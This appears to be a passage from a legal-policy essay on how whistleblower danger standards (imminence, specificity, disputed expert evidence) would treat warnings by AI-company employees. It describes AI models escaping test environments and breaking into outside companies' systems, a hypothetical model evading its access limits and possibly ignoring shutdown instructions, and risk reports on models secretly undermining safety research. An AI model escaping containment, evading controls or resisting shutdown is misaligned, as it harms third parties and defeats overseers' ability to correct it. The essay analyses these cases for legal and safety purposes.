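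The Court upheld a regulation that protects such refusals only when the worker reasonably believes that the job poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and has reason to believe that there is too little time to get help from the employer or OSHA. If the company had punished Deemer for filing a complaint, he would not have had to show that either condition was met. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* still distinguishes complaints from refusals, advising employees not to leave the worksite merely because they have filed a complaint.

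Federal railroad law makes the same distinction. A report only has to be made in good faith, but a worker who refuses to work because of a hazard must, according to OSHA, reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and that there is not enough time to eliminate it.

### Leaving work and raising an alert in France

The French Labour Code has separate articles for danger to the worker and danger to the public. The article on danger to the worker, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L4131-1*, applies when a worker has reasonable grounds to think that a work situation presents a serious and imminent danger (*danger grave et imminent*) to their life or health. The worker must alert the employer immediately and may leave. The employer may not require the worker to return while the danger lasts.

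French officials apply the word "imminent" strictly. The workplace safety institute INRS cites a 1993 government circular that defines it as liable to happen suddenly and soon. It gives the example of several bus drivers who stopped work after assaults, including one on a colleague a few days earlier. Their withdrawal was not legitimate, because the colleague drove a different line and nothing suggested an assault was coming on theirs.

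The article on public danger, by contrast, requires a serious risk but not an imminent one. Under French Business Law's *Article L4133-1*, a worker must alert the employer if they believe in good faith that the establishment's products or manufacturing processes pose a serious risk (*risque grave*) to public health or the environment. The worker signs and dates the alert in a special register. French Business Law's *Article D4133-1* requires the alert to include the product or process, any potential consequences, and other information that would help someone assess it, but not when the harm might occur. The trade union federation Solidaires notes that the employer may not punish a worker for raising such an alert.

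The difference makes sense because a worker who leaves stops production, while an alert requires only an entry in a register and a reply saying what the employer intends to do.

It is less clear how much the article on public danger would help someone at an AI company. A court would have to accept that a model is a "product" or that training is a "manufacturing process". The article also covers only products and processes *utilisés ou mis en œuvre* (in use or in operation). A warning about training methods that the company already uses might qualify, but one about a model it has not started to train probably would not. The present-use condition can therefore exclude some of the same warnings as an imminence requirement.

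### Hazardous waste

The US Resource Conservation and Recovery Act lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The waste may have been in the ground for decades, and the diseases it causes may take decades more to appear, so courts have had to decide what must be imminent.

In *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), a restaurant owner who had already removed petroleum from its land sued the land's former owners for the cleanup costs. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the waste no longer endangered anyone. It wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately". But the Court also approved an earlier ruling that the threat must exist now "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later". The two statements are consistent if "imminent"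 applies to the endangerment, which is the exposure to risk, and not to the injury.

Judge Selya (2006) explained this for a federal appeals court in *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc*. A chemical plant had put tons of mercury into Maine's Penobscot River, and two environmental groups wanted a former owner, Mallinckrodt, to pay for a study of the damage. Their main expert thought serious harm was "highly likely" but admitted that nobody had done the research needed to know whether there was a problem. Mallinckrodt argued that the law required grave harm to be more likely than not.

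The court disagreed. A "reasonable prospect" of harm was enough, provided that the threat was near and the potential harm serious. Selya wrote that a carcinogen released today poses a near threat even if the cancer it may cause would not appear for twenty years. The wording of the statute supported this reading. In 1980 Congress had changed a sister provision to cover waste that "may present" an endangerment, instead of waste that "is presenting" one, and in 1984 it used the same looser wording when it gave citizens the right to sue. The standard still had limits, since the trial judge had excluded risks that were remote in time, completely speculative or trivial.

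The court upheld an order for a study whose laboratory work alone would probably cost about $4 million. If a reasonable prospect of later harm can justify making a company spend millions to find out whether a danger exists, the law should probably protect an employee who only reports a danger, even if the harm isn't expected soon.

The comparison is limited, however, because the mercury was already in the river, at five times the concentration in the sediment of a comparable river, and neither case concerned a plant due to open in three months.

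### Why lawmakers ask for imminence

Criminal lawyers disagree about whether self-defense should require imminence. The usual rule allows force if a person reasonably believes it is necessary against an imminent unlawful attack. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, would drop the imminence requirement, asking why it should apply if force is the only way to stop the attack. A captive whose kidnapper plans to kill her next week may have her one chance of escape today. *Defending Imminence*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, argues instead that self-defense is a limited right to respond to aggression, and that imminence separates aggression from threats that are only potential.

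That defense of imminence does not apply to warnings, because an employee who reports a danger does not use force against anyone. Allhoff's question applies better. If preventing a harm requires a warning now, it is not obvious why it should matter legally that the harm is years away.

Lawmakers do have a practical reason to care how soon a harm is expected, because a near harm is usually easier to verify. An inspector can look at a worn screen and judge whether it will hold a person's weight, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. This makes early warnings about AI harder to check. Officials can still check a warning against evidence that exists now, and such evidence can be available long before anyone gets hurt, as the mercury readings from the Penobscot were. Before training starts, an official could examine the test results of the company's previous model, its plan for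 the next one and the safeguards it has decided to leave out. These would be useful even if the official did not accept the employee's forecast.

Urgency also matters because it leaves no time for other remedies. This explains the rule in *Whirlpool*, where the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that employees normally have no right to walk out because they can go to the employer or OSHA instead. But a warning is one of those other remedies, so a law that protected complaints only once the danger was imminent would make employees wait for protection until complaining could no longer do much good.

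With AI, waiting until harm is near could use up most of the time available to prevent it. The decision that matters may come long before any injury, when a developer begins training a model or lets staff use it internally. An AI agent that gets past its developer's controls, as OpenAI's did in 2026, can do damage before the company releases it.

The third reason is to limit false alarms. A shorter horizon excludes many dangers, as the arithmetic of the 0.1% monthly risk shows. But how much a false alarm matters depends on the action it triggers. When Congress was writing the workplace safety law in 1970, it considered letting Labor Department officials temporarily shut down all or part of a plant in cases of imminent danger, without going to a judge. Business groups feared abuse. Representative Daniels, who sponsored one version, said nobody had documented any basis for that fear, but he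 dropped the idea anyway, and the final act left it out. The act did, however, protect employees' complaints without requiring that the danger be imminent.

A legislature that wants a time limit for AI warnings could set it in years, for instance by covering harms expected within five years. Employees would then also know what period their probability estimates should cover. The legislature could reserve imminence for setting reporting deadlines, as some state AI laws do with their 24-hour incident reports, or for letting urgent warnings reach a wider audience.

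A rule based on the last chance to prevent harm also invites false alarms. AI companies make important decisions every week, and an employee could call any of those decisions the last chance to prevent a disaster. The rule excludes few warnings unless it requires the employee to explain why acting later would be harder.

### The planned-model warning

In this test warning, training starts in three months, and the employee sees a 5% chance of a deadly attack with the model within three years. Those facts leave out what happens in between. Suppose the company follows this schedule:

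| Months from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Training starts |
| 6 | Training ends and staff start using the model internally |
| 9 | The company releases the model |
| 9 to 36 | Someone may use it in an attack |

If the *harm* must be imminent, the warning does not qualify for protection today, because the attack is at least nine months away. Waiting would not help, because if the 5% is spread evenly over the 27 months after release, the chance of an attack in any one month is only about 0.19%, or 1 in 540. The attack becomes imminent only when somebody starts preparing it, and the employee will probably not know about that. In practice, a requirement of imminent harm would therefore never protect this warning.

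If the *exposure* must be imminent, a warning made today is still unprotected under the reading in *Meghrig*, which requires a threat that exists now. A warning in month 6 might be protected if the danger comes from internal use, or from a thief who could copy the finished model. By then the company has paid for the training, but a warning could still stop the release. If only the release counts as exposure, the employee is not protected until month 9, on the day the company releases the model and exposes the public to the risk.

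If the *last moment for prevention* must be imminent, the warning can qualify now, depending on how the employee expects the attack to happen. The employer's best reply is that the company can still prevent the harm after training starts, by testing the finished model and refusing to release it. This is a good reply if the employee fears an attack by an ordinary customer, but not if the employee fears theft, because the company can be certain that nobody steals the model only by not creating it. The employee could also argue that a company that has spent heavily on training will find it hard to hold the model back. This may well be true, but a strict last-moment rule would ignore it, because it shows only that prevention becomes harder after training, not that it becomes impossible.

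A warning also has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it:

*latest useful warning = date of the decision − time needed to investigate and respond*

If training starts in three months and an agency needs two months to investigate and respond, the employee has one month left to warn about the start of training. If the agency needs four months, the deadline passed a month ago. Refusing protection for that reason would be perverse, because the report could still affect the model's release. A better rule would ask whether waiting would make the harm substantially harder to prevent. The warning about the planned model meets that test more easily, and nobody has to identify a single final date.

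The danger standards in force or before Congress do not use this test, but they also do not contain the word "imminent". Under *Chambers*, a judge could treat the warning about the planned model as both improbable and distant. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act requires a failure to respond to the danger, so the employee may have to raise it internally first and wait for an answer while the three months run out. In New York, the employee would have to persuade a court that a plan to train a model "poses" a danger even though the model does not exist yet.

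British law is the most favorable of these on timing. Its phrase "likely to be endangered" covers future danger, with no time limit. If exposure to risk counts as being endangered, a firm plan to release the model could already meet the test.

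## Specific dangers and harms that have never happened

In October 2018 Ruth Etzel, a pediatrician who ran the children's health office at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said on CBS television that the government had no intention of seriously reducing the lead around children, and that as a result "our kids will continue to be poisoned". She had learned that the agency's national lead strategy would contain no new enforcement measures. The EPA later cut her pay and moved her to a lower post.

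In the Federal Circuit's *Etzel v. EPA* (2024), Etzel lost even though the harm she described was already happening and nobody disputed that it was serious. The judges accepted that she had said who was being harmed and by what. But she had not named any particular step that the EPA should have taken, so they treated her remarks as general criticism of its priorities.

If a specificity requirement can defeat a warning about lead poisoning, it can more easily defeat a warning about a harm that has never happened, because such a harm has no earlier victims and experts often disagree about how it would happen.

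### What courts mean by an ill-defined peril

The distinction goes back to the 1978 Senate committee report that gave the example of the reactor engineer. The committee wrote that, by contrast, an EPA employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment would get no protection.

In *Sazinski* (1997), the Merit Systems Protection Board put the contrast into words that courts still quote. The law does not protect someone who reveals a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no "particular person, place, or thing". This was meant to exclude complaints about an agency's general direction. Most employees think their employer should do more of something, and an official cannot investigate such a general complaint.

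The table shows how the Board and the Federal Circuit have applied the requirement.

| Warning | Protected? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandblasting had made the employee cough up blood, and others faced the same hazard (*Wojcicki*, 1996) | Yes | An injury had already happened |
| A named doctor prescribed a hepatitis C treatment for longer than recommended (*Hessami*, 2020) | Yes | A particular person and practice, with no clinical reason for it |
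| A facility had no suicide watch room (*Herman*, 1999) | No | No showing that anyone was likely to need it |
| The ability to detect nuclear blasts in space was declining (*Standley*, 2017) | No | Only a possibility, at an undefined time |

The Board also used the formula in 2005 against an employee who said poor security at a prison put the public at risk, according to *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief's Removal*.

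*Standley* is the closest of these to a warning about an AI catastrophe. Failing to notice a nuclear explosion could have enormous consequences, but the employee could not say when the failure would matter, and the court wanted "more than a possibility". *Standley* and *Etzel* are only weak authority, because neither ruling was designated as a precedent.

In 2008 the Federal Circuit summarized *Herman* as holding that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not count. Taken literally, that would exclude every warning of an unprecedented harm. The court can't have meant this, since it went on to say that a harm likely in the near future should usually qualify.

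The wording in *Sazinski* favors employees more than courts have. Read closely, it excludes a remote peril only if the peril also involves no particular person, place or thing. An AI model is a particular thing, so an employee who names the model could argue that the exclusion does not apply, however remote the danger. The likelihood factor in *Chambers* would still count against the warning, but the employer could no longer call the warning ill-defined.

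### Making an unprecedented danger specific

The reactor engineer did not need to point to an earlier accident. The warning was specific because it concerned a particular part of a particular reactor, and the reason that part mattered was known. The committee chose this example in 1978, a year before a loss of cooling partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

An employee of an AI company can offer similar facts: which system is dangerous, how it could lead to harm, what a test showed, and which safeguard is missing. Consider the extinction test warning, in which the employee sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a system kills everyone. A vague version might read:

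> This company is moving far too fast. Its systems could end up killing everyone, and nobody in charge cares.

Here is the same warning with made-up details:

> Last month the model R-4 got around its access limits in 6 of 200 test runs. On 1 March the company will put R-4 in charge of its data centers. The safety team asked for a shutdown system that R-4 cannot reach, and management cut it from the budget. Without that system, staff may be unable to stop R-4 if it ignores their instructions. The company should install the shutdown system before 1 March. I put the chance that this ends in human extinction at 1 in 1,000.

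An investigator could check the first three sentences without having an opinion about extinction. Unlike Etzel's interviews, the request to install the shutdown system identifies a definite action that the organization could take and has not taken.

The warning still does not explain how a model that staff cannot stop would go on to kill 8 billion people. The employee could describe a route, but each added detail makes the story less probable. Suppose the employee thinks there are four equally likely routes to extinction, no two of which could happen together, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. Each route has a probability of 1 in 4,000. If a court considers only the route in the warning, it will underestimate the danger by a factor of four, and being more specific will have weakened the employee's case. A court should instead treat the described route as an example of how the harm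 could happen, and judge likelihood across all the routes.

The checkable facts in a warning have to show something serious by themselves. This limits a problem employers could fairly raise, that employees who may leave out the last step can attach human extinction to any bad test result. A report that a model evades its limits and runs data centers without a reliable way to shut it down would meet this requirement, because that is serious even to someone who thinks extinction is impossible. A report that a chatbot sometimes gets dates wrong would fail it, whatever the employee says might follow from the errors.

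Giving details can also expose the employee to an accusation of improper disclosure. Chambers's statement about traffic accidents was specific partly because it included the number of officers on patrol, but her department had charged her with misconduct for discussing such numbers in public, according to the Federal Circuit. An AI employee who quotes test results runs the same risk, because the figures that make the warning specific are probably confidential.

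### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

At least one extremely specific claim about an unprecedented catastrophe has reached the courts. In March 2008, before the Large Hadron Collider started operating, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii to stop it. The machine, built near Geneva by the European physics laboratory CERN, collides beams of particles in a 27-kilometer ring.

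The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) lists three ways in which the two men thought the collisions could destroy the Earth:

- A runaway reaction could turn the planet into a "strangelet", a single lump of exotic matter.
- The collisions could create a tiny black hole, into which the Earth would fall.
- They could create a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which would set off another runaway reaction.

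The US government replied with a safety review by a group at CERN, which had found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a "major" federal action. Gillmor found that the collider was not a major federal action because the United States had paid too little of the construction cost and had no vote on CERN's governing council. It had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion, about 9%, and earlier courts had found that even 10% was too little. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the act so that it could take place in federal court.

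*LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reported that Wagner lost again two years later. The court agreed with the earlier ruling that the US government was the wrong party to sue, and added that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm".

By the standards of *Etzel*, the plaintiffs' claims were very specific. The plaintiffs named a machine and three mechanisms, and asked for a definite action. Their claims were also almost certainly wrong, and the collider has since run for years without harming anyone. A specificity requirement excludes vague warnings but does little to exclude detailed warnings based on poor evidence.

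### How a court could judge such a case

Johnson (2009), a law professor, asked in *The Black Hole Case* what a judge should do if a suit like this got past the question of jurisdiction, and argued that three of the usual legal tools would fail.

Before a trial, a court can issue an injunction ordering someone to stop if the case raises serious questions and continuing would cause much more hardship than stopping. If a lawsuit claims that a physics experiment could destroy the Earth, that harm would outweigh any delay to the research, so the ruling depends on whether the question is serious. A judge cannot work that out from the equations, and may have to hold the hearing within days.

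American judges screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether the theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. In this case, the decisive test would be to run the machine and risk the harm. Wide acceptance would also be weak evidence of safety, because the scientists whose agreement counts are the ones whose experiment is in question.

The third tool is cost-benefit analysis, and here Johnson reworked a calculation by the judge Richard Posner about an older collider on Long Island. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year for ten years and valued the loss at $500 trillion after discounting. In billions of dollars, the net benefit was

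*2.1 (research benefits) − 1.7 (costs) − 0.5 (risk of extinction) = −0.1*

so the collider was a bad investment. Posner had admitted to plucking the figure for annual benefits, $250 million, out of the air. Johnson raised it to $350 million and lowered the value of a human life from $50,000 to $35,000. The collider then came out $1.1 billion ahead. Neither set of inputs was better supported than the other, so the calculation could not settle anything.

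Johnson's proposal was that judges should examine the people and the process behind a safety claim, which they understand better than particle physics. A court would ask four questions:

1. Is the underlying theory new or still changing?
2. Could the scientists have made ordinary mistakes, such as a miscalculation or a bad assumption?
3. Could groupthink or the organization's culture have led them to overlook a danger?
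4. Do they have a personal stake in the answer?

Investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the piece of foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield.

Johnson pointed out that physicists had twice changed their argument about black holes. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable accelerator could make one. Two years later, theorists showed that the new collider might. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate, but in 2004 a leading expert questioned whether evaporation was certain, and CERN stopped relying on it. By 2008 the argument rested partly on observations of dense stars. Johnson thought this history was a reason for caution, though he considered a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

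The fact that a safety argument was replaced is weaker evidence than it looks. Careful scientists replace an argument when somebody finds a flaw in it, and a safety argument that was never revised may never have been examined. Johnson's other questions have a similar weakness. Nearly every large project has ambitious people and a tight schedule, so a judge who relied on these questions could find grounds to stop almost any project.

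They are more useful for deciding whether to protect a warning, since a mistake there does much less harm. They also suit AI company employees, who may be unable to prove that a model is dangerous but may know that the safety team had one week instead of six, that the person who approved the release gets a bonus for it, or that a manager deleted an objection from the final report. An investigator can check these specific facts even when the danger itself has no precedent.

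Johnson also found a precedent for acting against an improbable disaster. In a 1946 Kentucky case, a railroad asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountain above the tracks. The trial judge refused, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

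The mountain, the railway line and the cause of the danger were definite, though the chance of a slide hitting a train was small. The *Chambers* opinions treat likelihood as part of specificity, but this case shows that a danger can be both specific and improbable. It is only a partial analogy for an AI catastrophe, because everyone knew that landslides happen.

### Improbable catastrophes in environmental reviews

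If the collider had been a major federal action, the government would have had to apply a rule written for improbable catastrophes. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, oversees agencies' reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. Under an older version of its rules, agencies that went ahead with a project despite important gaps in knowledge had to describe the worst that could happen and indicate how probable it was.

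CEQ (1986) abolished this "worst case analysis". An agency that could not obtain the missing information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarize the credible science and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. It had to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which the rule defined to include catastrophic ones "even if their probability of occurrence is low". These catastrophic effects counted only if the analysis of them had the support of credible scientific evidence, was not based on "pure conjecture", and was "within the rule of reason", meaning that agencies did not have to pursue every remote possibility.

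Under the 1986 rule, an event could be foreseeable even if it was very improbable and had never happened before, provided that somebody had good evidence for how it might happen. In everyday speech, by contrast, "foreseeable" suggests something fairly likely.

CEQ's 1985 proposal required credible scientific support for the impacts, whereas the final rule required it for the analysis of those impacts. This change helps with unprecedented harms, because nobody can have direct evidence of an event that has never occurred, but scientists can still support an analysis of it with tests, measurements and established theory.

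The law review note *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* welcomed the rule as replacing worst-case analysis with a "qualitative probability threshold". On this reading, agencies could still ignore an effect for being too unlikely, although CEQ had declined to say how unlikely. The rule-of-reason condition supports this interpretation. But the text mainly emphasizes evidence, and it expressly says that low probability alone does not exclude a catastrophe.

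The rule lasted almost four decades, until CEQ rescinded its regulations under the act, including this definition, in 2025. The act still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, but it does not specify whether an improbable catastrophe can be one. That now depends on each agency's own procedures and on the courts.

The wording is still a good model for a danger standard. A legislature could protect an employee who reasonably believes that credible evidence supports a warning of catastrophe and that the warning is not pure conjecture. This would at least clarify what "foreseeable" means, which matters because some state AI laws refer to a "foreseeable and material risk". But the wording would need to be adjusted, because a federal agency has scientists and months to prepare its analysis, while an employee may have seen only one alarming test. The employee should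 need only enough evidence to justify an investigation.

### What a warning would have had to say before the 2026 test escapes

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The best known is the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, which began, according to Sayidali and colleagues, when a model left its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Merken and Scarcella, Anthropic reported that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

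Suppose an employee at each company had been worried beforehand. At Anthropic, someone who noticed the mistake could have warned very specifically that the test was supposed to be isolated but was connected to the internet, and that the model in it had been instructed to attack. Anyone with access could have checked the connection and cut it.

The OpenAI employee would have had a harder task, because nobody knew about the flaw. A law that required the employee to identify it would have made a protected warning impossible. The employee could still have named the test and the model, and pointed out that the company was using software to confine a model it was testing for skill at breaking into software. If there was no second barrier, or nobody was watching for unexpected connections, the warning could have included that too. Similarly, the body armor designer in *Braga* could not say which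 soldier would step on a mine.

Neither employee could have predicted which outside company the model would reach. This should not matter, because *Sazinski* mentions a particular person, place *or* thing, and the test environment is a thing.

The employee would have had the most trouble showing that the danger was substantial, because a break-in at a software company may not endanger public health, public safety or national security. The employee would have had to explain what else the model could reach, such as a hospital or a power company. That would have made the warning more serious but also more speculative, since the models in the known incidents did not cause a disaster of that kind.

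These incidents have made the next warning easier to give, because an employee who says that a model could escape from a test can now point to cases in which it happened. Courts are much more comfortable with past harm than with predictions. Someone who gave the same warning in early 2026 would have had less evidence, although the warning would have been just as accurate and more useful. The incidents also support the first step of the extinction warning, since they show that models can get past the limits that developers set, but they don't show how likely an escaped model would be to kill anyone.

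## When experts dispute the evidence

In the disputed-evidence test warning, experts disagree about whether test results are a sign of misalignment. The employee estimates a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths over five years. The employer estimates a 0.01% chance, which is 200 times lower.

A judge could take the dispute as proof that the danger is speculative and refuse protection. A judge could also treat the two figures as a range and use the lower, the higher or their average. Or the law could treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate, and protect the employee for pointing it out.

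### A debatable policy at Nellis Air Force Base

Under one American rule, disagreement defeats a whistleblower's claim. The rule comes from the Federal Circuit's decision in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a case about college courses.

John White ran the off-duty education programs at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In the early 1990s the Air Force was developing quality standards for the colleges that taught on its bases, including standards for libraries, classroom hours and placement tests. Colleges complained to White that the standards were academically unsound and too expensive to meet. In May 1992 he repeated the criticisms at a meeting with Air Force officials and warned that some colleges might leave. The Air Force "lost confidence" in his support for the program and moved him to an administrative job outside education, at the same pay.

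White said he had disclosed gross mismanagement, not a danger. In 2004 the court held that in a policy dispute, mismanagement is "gross" only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people". An earlier ruling in the case, which lasted more than a decade, produced the disinterested-observer test for reasonable belief.

White could not show that. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part, and the court could not tell whether the letters reflected a consensus or a minority view. By 1996 the Air Force had dropped the program, after one of its own reports found the benefits insignificant compared with the extra work and cost. This did not help his case, because an agency can abandon a policy that is still debatable.

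The rule is a little more generous than it sounds. The critics do not have to be unanimous because, as the court put it, "Not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." An agency also cannot win by producing information the employee had no reasonable way to obtain. That second point could matter a lot at an AI company, where the employer may hold test results the employee has never seen.

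Even so, the disputed-evidence warning would fail this test immediately, because some qualified experts think the results are harmless, which makes the matter debatable. Better evidence would help only if it ended the debate, and a higher death toll would not help at all.

### Whether the rule covers dangers

It does not. In 2008 the Federal Circuit told the Board not to apply this test to Teresa Chambers's warnings. The rule is still in use. The same court quoted it in 2017 in *Stevens v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, but only for claims of gross mismanagement.

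*White* also exempts reports of lawbreaking. An employee can reasonably believe that the employer has broken a law even when lawyers could argue about it. Warnings of danger now get similar treatment. Under the debatable-matter rule, the employee loses if a reasonable person could defend the employer's decision, whereas the reasonable-belief test requires the employee to show only that a reasonable person could see the danger. When informed experts are split, both conditions are met, so the outcome depends on which test applies.

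An employer could still use disagreement among experts to argue that a warning isn't protected. The likelihood factor in *Chambers* lets a judge call a contested forecast speculative. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employers another argument, because it protects warnings about a failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. A company could argue that reasonable managers disagree about what response is appropriate, which is very close to the argument that defeated White. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

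A rule that treated expert disagreement as a ground for refusing protection would have a serious flaw, because an employer can create a dispute whenever it wants by asking a second expert for a more comforting reading of the tests. Disagreement does give some reason to call a danger speculative. If two competent people look at the same evidence and differ by a factor of 200, the evidence does not establish much.

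Such a rule would also treat a disputed warning as an unsupported one. Chambers gave no facts to support her prediction that a monument would be lost. When experts dispute the evidence, there are facts behind the warning, and the experts disagree about what they mean.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned against launching in cold weather because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Managers went ahead, and all seven crew members died. The engineers had no large statistical trials. The paper argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and somebody has to extract them from experts' qualitative judgments. When a decision can't wait, there is nothing better to use. The case shows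 that a warning can deserve attention before anyone has settled the probability, though one vindicated warning does not show how often disputed warnings turn out to be right.

### How far apart the experts are on AI

Real estimates of AI risk differ by about as much as the factor of 200 in the example. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparable collapse. Eight weeks of reading and discussion barely changed their estimates. The median went from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.1% to 0.12% in the skeptical group, which left the two groups apart by a factor of about 170.

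A larger survey shows how much wording affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so their answers should have been lower, but the median was 10%.

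In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill in virology.

Respondents answered these surveys before the models of 2026 existed, and their estimates are opinions, not measurements. The estimates would not prove any particular employee right, but they make it hard for a company to say that no reasonable person could believe in a risk of a few percent.

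### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Experts can also agree on the size of a risk and still dispute the evidence for it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, including through misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model secretly undermining safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

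METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

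Suppose an Anthropic employee had warned in July that the company could not rule out severe misalignment. The company could have cited METR's conclusion that the risk was low, while the employee could have cited METR's opinion of the evidence. A court that looked only at the conclusion would miss that it depends on the model's limited abilities, which stop being a safeguard once its successor is more capable. Somebody could also reasonably use "low" for either 2% or 0.01%.

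METR's other reviews were similar. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating AI research. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

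More access to evidence does not necessarily end the dispute. Anthropic showed METR extensive confidential data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside experts could not help interpret it. If a danger standard required a consensus, an employee with access to such evidence might never meet it.

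### Averaging 2% and 0.01%

If disagreement does not disqualify a warning, a court or an official may still want a single number. The obvious way to get one is to average the two estimates:

*(2% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 = 1.005%*

The result is about half the employee's figure and 100 times the employer's. The higher estimate dominates the average, and it continues to matter even if the employee gets much less than half the weight:

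| Weight on the employee's 2% | Average probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.005% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.209% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.12 |

Suppose we give the employee's estimate a weight of 10%, meaning there is a 10% chance that the employee has read the tests correctly and the risk is 2%, and a 90% chance that the employer has and the risk is 0.01%. The overall risk is then 0.209%, about 21 times the employer's figure. Someone who thinks the employee is probably wrong should therefore still put the risk well above the employer's number.

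Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the employee says 20% instead of 2%, the equal-weight average rises to about 10%. The employer cannot lower the average as much, because even an estimate of zero would leave it at 1% if the employee says 2%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority of very high answers similarly helped make the mean three times the median.

Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean instead, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is about 0.14%, or 1.4 expected deaths. High outliers influence it less than they influence the ordinary average, so an employee has less ability to raise the result by exaggerating the risk. But low outliers influence it more, so an employer can lower the result by understating the risk. If the employer claimed that the risk was one in a trillion, the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 7 million,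 and a claim of zero would reduce it to zero.

The median resists both, but a well-informed minority may have no effect on it. If nine experts say 0.01% and one says 2%, the median is 0.01%, even if the expert who said 2% is the only one who ran the tests.

None of these formulas belongs in a danger standard. An average is useful to an official who has to decide what to do about the model and can ask each expert for reasons before choosing the weights. The employee needs to know before giving a warning whether it will qualify, but cannot know what estimate the employer will later put forward. A fairer standard would use the highest estimate that a reasonable expert could reach from the evidence the employee had. In this case that could be 2%, if the test results support it.

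### When the safety case may be wrong

The employer might reply that its own estimate comes from a careful analysis and deserves nearly all the weight. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a careful analysis that yields a tiny probability should not have the last word. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

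*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

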